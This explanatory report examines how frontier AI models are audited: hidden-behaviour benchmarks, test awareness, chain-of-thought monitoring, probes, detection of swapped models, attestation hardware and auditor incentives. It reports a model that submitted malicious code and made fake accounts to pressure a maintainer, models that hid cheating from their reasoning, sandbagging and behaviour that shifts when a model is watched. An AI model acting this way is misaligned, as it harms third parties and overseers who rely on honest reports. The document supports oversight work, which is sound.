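| Chat, plus records of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another AI model that wrote a wide range of prompts for each technique. Without it, the three best techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent barely used them. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could give the model raw text to continue, it never did. Extra tools could also make the audit worse. When the agent had records from the other auditing program, it used many of its questions to follow up ideas from them and missed behaviours it usually found by itself.

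How a model had acquired its behaviour and learned to conceal it made an even larger difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent with the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a frontier model with a real hidden trait would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. But they also expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025.

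AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor raises a false alarm, because all of its models have something to find and the agent isn't penalized for wrong guesses. False alarms are a concern because the human auditors in the UK game accused all three honest models in the first phase.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can treat a test differently only if something in it reveals that it is a test. A 2025 study by the research programme MATS and Apollo Research used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets to measure how well models can distinguish tests from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that leading models were nearly as good as people at this, particularly when the model was working as an agent. They could often also work out what a test was for, but they tended to overestimate the likelihood that they were being tested.

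Mistaking a real situation for an exercise is also dangerous, because the model may then behave worse. In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with its cyber safeguards turned off and with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that this caused no real-world harm.

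Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that the model attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

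Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a game. This seems right, because a model that convinces itself for bad reasons that a test is unreal could reach the same conclusion about real work at a customer's company.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less but more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If the models improved only because they recognised the test, the improvement could disappear in ordinary use. An auditor could compare the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't. If attacks are equally rare in both,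 better training is the likelier explanation, but only if the model always says when it suspects a test.

An auditor may often be unable to find what a model hides. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, examines how models respond to different users. The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, divided equally among famous people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. When the user was identified as a famous person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would in an ethical dilemma.

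Some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. When the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender, Claude was 14 points more suspicious than it was of an ordinary user. Zhong and colleagues also tested Askell's identity on 24 models from six families. Reported confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

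Among older models, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in its reasoning in 30 per cent of cases and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 in 64 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3 per cent, yet their behaviour still changed. (Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent.)

Zhong and colleagues don't consider these shifts obviously harmful so far, but the shifts give auditors a practical reason to use accounts that look like customers' accounts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes the user's email address in the material the model reads, so an evaluator who works from a company account may reveal their identity to the model. In the Transluce experiments, Claude's behaviour shifted in the same direction for unknown people who worked at AI organisations as for the famous ones, though by less.

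### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning is very useful to an auditor when it reveals what the model is hiding, and developers rely on written reasoning too. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes monitorability, or how well people can identify what a model is doing, as a core part of the company's safety cases.

Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is much weaker evidence, and a developer can weaken it further by mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its work. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms associated with cheating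 became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning over the course of training. But signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Suppose the model cheated 100 times at the start and, in line with the 26 per cent rise, 126 times at the end. In its reasoning, it would have mentioned about 89 cases at the start and 80 at the end. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter.

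Google had a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, according to the report, which is quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning cheating. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. But the penalty was accidental, so an auditor can't rely on a company's policy and should check the training records for anything that rewarded or punished the reasoning.

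Even without such accidents, OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Its researchers measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control their reasoning when they do write it. Models with better initial training did more without written reasoning, and later training could give them more control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Its warning is believable because its own safety cases depend on this kind of monitoring continuing to work.

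Developers also don't always measure these properties before release. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this at release because the test for it didn't exist yet.

An auditor should therefore compare a model's reasoning with what it did. This works well when the action leaves its own evidence, as writing malicious code does, but badly for sandbagging, where the only visible action is a wrong answer. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases, when the reasoning is the main clue.

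### Reading the model's internals

An auditor with white-box access can look for signs of dishonesty that don't appear in a model's output. The simplest tool is a probe. To build one, the auditor has the model process honest and dishonest statements and finds a pattern of internal activity that separates the two. The auditor then looks for that pattern during a test.

In the UK game, a probe correctly flagged Cedar in the first phase, while the auditors' other methods were clearing it. But probes also reacted to Baobab's harmless habit of overusing double negatives. The auditors noticed this but had no clean way to correct for it. They weren't sure the probes were detecting dishonesty at all, so they mostly ignored them, including the one that was right. Before an auditor can act on a probe's result, someone has to establish how often the probe is wrong on models like the one being audited.

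The AuditBench results are mixed. One of its hidden behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 investigations of one model. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, revealed features about AI governance, and the agent then succeeded in 8 of 16. But when the agent could write the first words of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15 of 16 without access to the model's internals.

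No internal tool helped the agent find the behaviour of praising Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue was enough for the agent to succeed in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

Internal evidence can also be correct without helping the auditor. In a model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder found features about the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about coding. Altering a model's activity to make it more honest often led it to confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them. Across the five internal tools, the success rate rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but fell by almost 4 percentage points on those with the strongest training against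 confessing.

These results make it doubtful that an auditor can find what a model hides just by inspecting its internals. They are weaker evidence against white-box access in general, because the best method in the UK game, training on one correct answer, requires changing the model's weights.

### What a clean audit is worth

Since audits both miss hidden traits and raise false alarms, the value of a result depends on how often they do each. Suppose that 10 per cent of models hide something, and that an audit catches half of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

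| | Audit flags it | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hides something | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Model hides nothing | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Of the 905 models that pass, 50 are hiding something, so a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is hiding something only from 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. Of the 95 that the audit flags, 50 are hiding something, so a flag raises the chance to about 53 per cent. A flag is therefore a strong reason to investigate further but a poor basis for a public accusation.

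Whether a clean result justifies release depends on what the model might be hiding. Suppose one in five hidden traits is dangerous and, as in the earlier example, Tarn breaks even at about a 1 per cent chance of danger. The chance of danger is 2 per cent before the audit and about 1.1 per cent after a clean one, so Tarn should still hold the model back. If a second audit with the same error rates also finds nothing, the chance that the model hides something falls to about 3 per cent and the chance of danger to 0.6 per cent, which is low enough for release.

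The second audit helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two teams that read transcripts would probably both have missed Cedar, whereas a team that trained the model would have had a much better chance of finding it. A regulator that can afford two audits should therefore want them to use different methods.

All of this assumes that the false alarm rate is 5 per cent. In the second phase of the UK game, the auditors caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused two of the three honest models. With those rates, a flagged model would have an 8 per cent chance of hiding something and a cleared model a 14 per cent chance, so the flagged model would be the less likely of the two to be hiding something. Five models are far too few to estimate how auditors would do in practice. But an audit firm that has never measured its error rates on models with known traits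 can't tell its clients which set of rates is closer to its own.

### Watching real use or building better tests

Experts disagree about what to do when a model may recognise a test. Chiodo, the mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors can't trust test environments alone and need to "sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its study of user identities, replied that sampling real conversations "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

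Chiodo's best argument for examining real use is that nobody has to make it look realistic. Many tests use made-up names and companies, and Zhong and colleagues think these tests may systematically miss behaviour that depends on who is really involved. Steinhardt's best argument for testing is that it can reveal a problem before it causes harm. Testers can also set up situations that are rare in ordinary use, such as an opportunity to sabotage the company's next model. A random sample of customers' conversations would need to be enormous to include such a situation.

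Developers can uncover serious incidents by searching old transcripts, but they can also miss some. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, which found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic missed a fourth case, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts. It found those transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automated filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other cases as serious.

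The search covered records of tests and training, so it doesn't show whether sampling customers' conversations would work, and such sampling would also raise privacy problems. It does show that a company can search on this scale, which weakens the objection that a sample will miss rare events. But it supports Steinhardt's point about timing, because the fourth incident was about seven months old when Anthropic found it. The search also relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour, so an auditor would want to plant incidents and check whether the search finds them.

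Auditors could combine the two approaches by building tests from real tasks, with customers' permission and with personal details removed. A model would have fewer clues that such a task was a test, and the auditor could add a temptation that seldom arises in ordinary use. But that temptation, the most important part of the test, would still be artificial.

Companies can also monitor an agent as it works and block harmful actions, which addresses Steinhardt's complaint about timing better than reading old transcripts does. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make such monitoring possible. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had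 anticipated.

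## How can anyone know that the audited model is the one in use?

An auditor examines a system for a few weeks, but customers may use the product for months afterward. The product they use can differ from the audited system in three ways. Tarn might update the model after the auditors leave. Its servers might send some customers to a different model. Or Tarn might have prepared a special version for the audit, in which case the auditor's opinion never described the real product. Honest companies update and reroute constantly, so a mismatch is usually not a sign of fraud, but it can still make the audit's conclusion wrong.

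### How fast an audit goes out of date

Suppose auditors had finished examining Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the day of its release in June 2026. The service was then passing some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without notifying users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company had disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document, and that it agreed the next day to make the switch visible. *Redeploying Fable 5* describes a new filter that Anthropic added after someone reported a way around the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic also changed the biology filter on 6 August, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A finding about how Fable 5 handles questions on viruses would therefore have been out of date within two months. The changes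 may well have made the product safer, but nobody could have learned that from the audit.

A company can also change a product's behaviour by rewriting its standing instructions, without changing the model or its filters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that this went wrong three times in 2025 with the version of Grok on the social network X. The developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees twice and a bad update once. If Tarn connected its model to a service that orders laboratory supplies, a novice could get much more practical help even though the weights would be identical. An audit can also become less relevant when people use the product differently. If hospitals started using Tarn's model to advise patients, the weapons audit would still be accurate but would not address the hospitals' main worry.

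Outsiders often don't hear about changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which other software reaches a model, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its possible next words. Over more than four months they detected 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They asked some of the providers, and Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but wouldn't share details. Nearly all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none affected the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the changes may have been harmless.

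### When should an opinion lapse?

Brundage and colleagues propose checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and security, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest, including the product's settings and the behaviour of its public interface. Each certificate would name the version, safeguards and means of access it covers, and would lapse after a set time. If any of these no longer applied, the certificate would drop to a lower status until someone had reviewed the change. The company would also warn its auditor of planned changes.

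The hard part is deciding which changes are large enough to reopen an audit. Lawyers call such a change a "substantial modification". Financial auditors have thresholds for how large an error must be to matter, but Brundage and colleagues find no consensus on an equivalent for AI. How much the weights change is a poor guide. The method that Chauvin and colleagues used can detect a single step of further training, which will usually be harmless, while one new sentence in the standing instructions could undo a safeguard without changing the weights at all. Auditors would never finish if every change reopened the audit, but a rule based only on version numbers would let a company avoid audits by keeping the old number.

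A better rule would depend on the safety claim. Tarn's safety case relied on attackers needing two days to get past the safeguards for every day of useful work. Tarn could repeat a short version of that test after each update, and reopen the audit if the figure fell below an agreed level. It should compare each result with the audited version's rather than the previous update's. A 2 per cent cut in evasion time would look trivial after one update, but twenty such cuts would reduce two days to about 1.3. This rule would still miss dangers that the original case didn't consider, so it can't replace the periodic audits.

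### Customers who get a different model

Sending a request to another model can be a safeguard. When a filter flags a request to Fable as risky, a less capable Claude model answers it, and the user sees a notice. OpenAI similarly rerouted suspicious traffic from its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that customers can see in their logs which model replied. An auditor who knows about such a system can test whether it catches the right requests. The danger is an undisclosed route, such as one to a version of Tarn's model without filters.

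In November 2026 a software engineer complained that Claude models sabotage machine-learning research. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that an Anthropic spokesperson denied degrading answers about such research as the service produces them, but said the company had limited some AI research skills in Fable 5.2 during training. Without disclosure, a user who receives a bad answer cannot tell whether the cause was a swapped model, limits imposed in training or an ordinary mistake.

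Resellers have a stronger motive to cheat, because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. The three resellers may not be typical, and such identity checks can be wrong, but an evaluator who buys access from a reseller risks testing the wrong model.

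### Probing for a swapped model

Suppose a service sends a share q of its requests to another model, and a test question, or probe, reveals that model with probability d. One probe then exposes the swap with probability qd, and n probes all miss it with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the number needed for 95 per cent detection:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − qd)

| Share of requests swapped | Chance that a probe reveals the other model | Probes needed |
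|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 59 |
| 10% | 10% | 299 |
| 1% | 50% | 598 |
| 1% | 10% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume that the service picks requests at random. If it picks accounts instead, 59 probes from one account might all reach the genuine model. With 10 per cent of accounts affected, an auditor would need to probe from 29 separate accounts, with enough probes from each to be sure which model it reaches.

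The formula also assumes that a probe never raises a false alarm. If each probe wrongly suggested a swap 1 per cent of the time, 59 probes of an honest service would still produce at least one false alarm about 45 per cent of the time. Auditors therefore usually have to compare whole patterns of answers, which takes more probes. No number of probes is enough if the service recognises them and always sends them to the genuine model.

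Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the available methods for checking which model is in use in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. They focused on quantized models, copies that store each weight less precisely and so cost less to run. A classifier that can tell different companies' models apart by their style did no better than chance at distinguishing a model from its quantized copy. Ordinary benchmarks didn't help much either. The original 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 78.2 per cent on a test of general knowledge, and one quantized copy scored 77.8. Asking a model to identify itself was also unreliable, because a provider can instruct it to give another name.

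A statistical comparison of the answers' wording worked better on large models. But when the provider mixed the two sources so that only 20 per cent of answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. Word probabilities gave a much stronger signal, but many providers don't reveal them, and the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method reliably catches a provider determined to cheat.

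Later methods are far cheaper, but they don't overturn that conclusion. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number from a list. Models differ in which options they pick most often, so the pattern of choices can identify the model. The test uses 250 requests, which cost less than 5 cents in total. Across 240 pairings of 16 models, it had high detection rates when the provider had substituted another model on every request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a small change to the model can alter how often it gives each one. This test performed as well as methods that use word probabilities, and it cost a thirtieth as much as the next best test that reads only the answers.

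Miao and colleagues warn that changed settings alone can make an honest service fail their test, and that a reseller could recognise the probes. The test also needs a trusted source for comparison. When the test is used on a reseller, that source is the developer's own service, but an auditor checking the developer has none. The auditor could instead record the model's pattern of choices during the audit and later compare it with answers given to ordinary customer accounts. A match would be decent evidence that Tarn still sells the model it submitted.

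### When a company prepares for the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent for a product that behaved differently under inspection. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting them with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

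An online service can do this more easily than a carmaker, because it sees every question the inspector asks. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements that came up. This made the service look much cleaner to the regulators than it was.

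Mathematical work on such audits mostly concerns whether a yes-or-no system treats two groups equally. It shows that an auditor must, among other things, plan in advance to keep some expectations secret. An auditor usually has an idea of how an honest system would answer, perhaps from similar public models. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proves that if a company knows exactly which answers the auditor would find believable, it can always choose a set of answers that looks both honest and fair.

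The auditor also has to stop the company from changing its answers later. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the company must stand by every answer and that the auditor knows what general type of model it uses. Each answer then rules out some of the models the company could be running. The audit is safe from manipulation once all the remaining models would give nearly the same audit result. This works best for simple models. A frontier model could give almost any answers to the auditor's questions and still behave in almost any way elsewhere, so the answers rule out very little.

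Hiding which answers the auditor will check is a more practical defence. Suppose a lender's software approves two groups at rates that differ by one percentage point more than the law allows. If the auditor checks 400 applications, half from each group, the lender can pass by changing two answers. Godinot and colleagues would require the lender to answer 2,000 applications and commit to the results. The auditor would then read 400 of those answers, chosen at random, using a cryptographic method that prevents the lender from learning which. By their formula, the lender would have to change about 220 answers to be 95 per cent sure of passing.

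The auditor also includes a few applications whose true answers it already knows. If it includes five, and each has an 80 per cent chance of going unrecognised, it would catch the lender about 2 per cent of the time in the ordinary audit and 37 per cent of the time in the hidden one. A lender willing to accept a lower chance of passing could reduce its risk of being caught by changing fewer answers. In experiments on real datasets, hiding the questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8 per cent of the data.

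The known answers matter most in an audit like Tarn's. If Tarn answered all 2,000 questions with a separate, well-behaved model, hiding the auditor's selection would achieve nothing. The auditor could discover the difference only by asking some of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts, much as the researchers tested the Volkswagens on the road.

### Fingerprints and protected hardware

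Cryptography could replace some of this detective work with proof. The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. An auditor can record the hashes of Tarn's model, filters and standing instructions, and later check whether the files have changed. But matching files don't prove that Tarn's servers use those files to answer customers.

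Protected hardware can link the audited model to the one in use. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in, a process called attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed around such chips.

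1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test.
2. The chip starts a publicly known program in its sealed area, and both the auditor and the developer check the signature.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted questions. Neither can see what the other sent.
4. The program runs the test and publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the hashes of the model and the test to the score.
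5. When customers use the product, another protected chip loads the model only if its hash matches the record. Each reply comes with a signature that the customer can check.

Customers who check the signatures would detect an update, a swapped model or a special audit version, because a model with a different hash could not produce a valid reply. But the signature covers only what runs inside the sealed area, so Tarn could still change a filter that runs elsewhere. The hardware also cannot stop a model from recognising a test by itself and behaving better during it.

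The prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on ordinary processors, producing 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Graphics chips with built-in protection lose much less speed. Cai and colleagues ran a model of the same size on one of Nvidia's H100 chips and found that protection reduced its total output by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once, and by about 15 per cent when it handled one.

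Size is therefore a bigger obstacle than speed. Schnabl and colleagues reported in 2025 that the protection did not extend across several graphics chips, and a frontier model needs many. Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break into sealed areas. Running the same audit on chips from several makers would make a false result less likely, but it would give thieves more places to attack, since breaking into any one of them would be enough to steal the model.

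### Proof without special chips

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. Tarn would first publish a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it could supply a mathematical proof that the committed model had produced it. Anyone could check the proof without learning the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the idea to test scores. A developer could prove that its committed model obtained a certain score on a given set of texts, or prove a figure comparing it with another saved version of the model. The proof covers only the calculation, so it doesn't show whether the test is any good.

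Such proofs take a lot of computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights. One proof took 388 seconds to produce and about 2 seconds to check. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, nearly 60 times as many. *NanoZK* (2026) divides the work by proving each layer of a model separately, which keeps some of the proofs to about 2 kilobytes. But proving one part of a layer needed more than 128 gigabytes of memory when the layer was 512 numbers wide, and the layers of an 8-billion-weight Llama model are eight times as wide.

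The 2026 paper that measured zkLLM also proposes a much lighter method, which takes milliseconds. It checks the calculations along one path through the model instead of all of them. Its proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and they reveal the weights along the path. A single check also offers less certainty than a full proof because it could miss a false calculation elsewhere in the model.

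An auditor could check a random sample of Tarn's answers instead of requiring a proof of every one. If Tarn had ten million conversations a day and spent 388 seconds on a proof for each, it would need about 45,000 machines working around the clock. But if 10 per cent of the answers came from another model and a proof always exposed the swap, checking 29 randomly chosen answers would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, and one machine could produce those proofs in a little over three hours. Tarn couldn't recognise test questions and treat them differently, because the auditor would choose from answers that customers had already received. Tarn would have to log a hash of every answer as it sent it, before learning which ones the auditor would pick. These figures assume a model with only 7 billion weights, and nobody has yet shown that full proofs are practical for a model the size of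 Tarn's.

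## Who should check the evidence, and who should choose and pay them?

Randomly sampling answers from Tarn's logs would expose a swapped model only if the auditor wanted to find one. An audit firm that hopes Tarn will hire it again next year has a reason to check fewer answers or to describe a doubtful result favorably. An audit's reliability therefore depends on who the auditor works for as well as on the methods used.

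### Six possible checkers

The candidates differ in what they can see, what they know, whom they depend on and what they can do about a bad result.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Incentive | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's internal audit department | Almost everything, if the board supports it | Knows the company well, but may lack safety specialists | Its staff depend on the company for their jobs | Can warn the board |
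| A firm the developer hires | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Varies widely | Wants the developer to hire it again | Can give a bad opinion or resign |
| A licensed IVO, as in the FRONTIER Act | The company's full operations and records | Must meet a government minimum | Wants repeat business, but could lose its licence | Reports to the government |
| A government institute (AISI in Britain, CAISI in the US) | Whatever developers agree to share | AISI is strong at testing models | Doesn't need the developer's money, but politicians control its budget | Can publish or advise ministers |
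| An insurer | Whatever it demands before selling cover | Little experience with frontier models | Loses money if it underestimates the risk | Can raise the price or refuse cover |
| Researchers working without permission | The public product | Varies widely | Gain from finding faults, but risk a ban or a lawsuit | Can publish |

None of the six currently has full access, independence from the developer and the power to stop a release.

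Internal audit is the least familiar of these in AI, though listed companies and banks have long had it. The head of the department reports to the board, so managers can't easily hide a finding. Gomez and colleagues compare three ways of staffing it. In-house staff pose the smallest security risk but are the least independent, while a fully outsourced team is the most independent but poses the largest security risk. They favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists and decides how much each may see. They also find that audits of models cost the most and audits of governance the least.

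An internal audit can help a board that wants to know the truth. It is much less useful when a founder who wants to release the model dominates the board. The public may also never learn what the audit found. Its records can still save an outside auditor a lot of work.

### When the company picks and pays

In most industries the audited company chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report, as Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. An auditor that reports bad news may lose the client, and other companies may avoid an auditor with a reputation for strictness.

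Much of Tarn's safety case depends on judgement, such as whether its red team was as skilled as real attackers. Even an honest auditor who likes Tarn and needs the fee can give it the benefit of each doubt and believe the result. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who think auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved in a client's interests. They also cite a study of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

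Refusing fees removes only part of the problem, because evaluators also need the company to invite them back. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, notes that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess. The developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves room for a company to decide when one would be useful.

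### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

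Nobody thought the audit system worked. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

The researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Over two years, starting in 2009, they changed four things for about half of the plants, chosen at random.

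1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew these "back-checks" could happen, but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

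Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 6 per cent of audits. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad firms with good ones.

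The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the way the regulator punished offenders, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in under 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit.

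Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They couldn't tell how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid a bonus for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random. They also warn that back-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

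They think the parts depend on one another. Suppose, for example, that an auditor makes $2 million a year from Tarn and expects to keep it as a client for five years, but would lose it by giving a bad opinion. Giving an honest bad opinion would then cost the auditor $10 million. If a regulator rechecks one audit in five and always spots a false opinion, the penalty has to exceed $50 million (10/0.2) to make lying unprofitable. But if the regulator assigns the auditors, pleasing Tarn brings no future business, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

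### How far it carries over to AI

The Gujarat auditors measured quantities that a second engineer could measure again ten days later. Parts of an AI audit can be rechecked in the same way. Another team could rerun Tarn's 3,000 weapons requests on a stored copy of the model, or check whether the server logs exist. But no one can similarly recheck the claim that Tarn's red-teamers are as good as real attackers, so there is no known right answer to use in awarding a bonus for accuracy. Paying for accuracy could even do harm if it led auditors to concentrate on the parts of a safety case that are easiest to measure.

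The market for auditing frontier AI developers is also much smaller. Forty-two audit firms worked in the study area in the first year, but only a handful of organisations can audit a frontier developer, and one picked at random might have no biologists. A regulator could draw one from a shortlist of qualified teams and assign it for several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's business.

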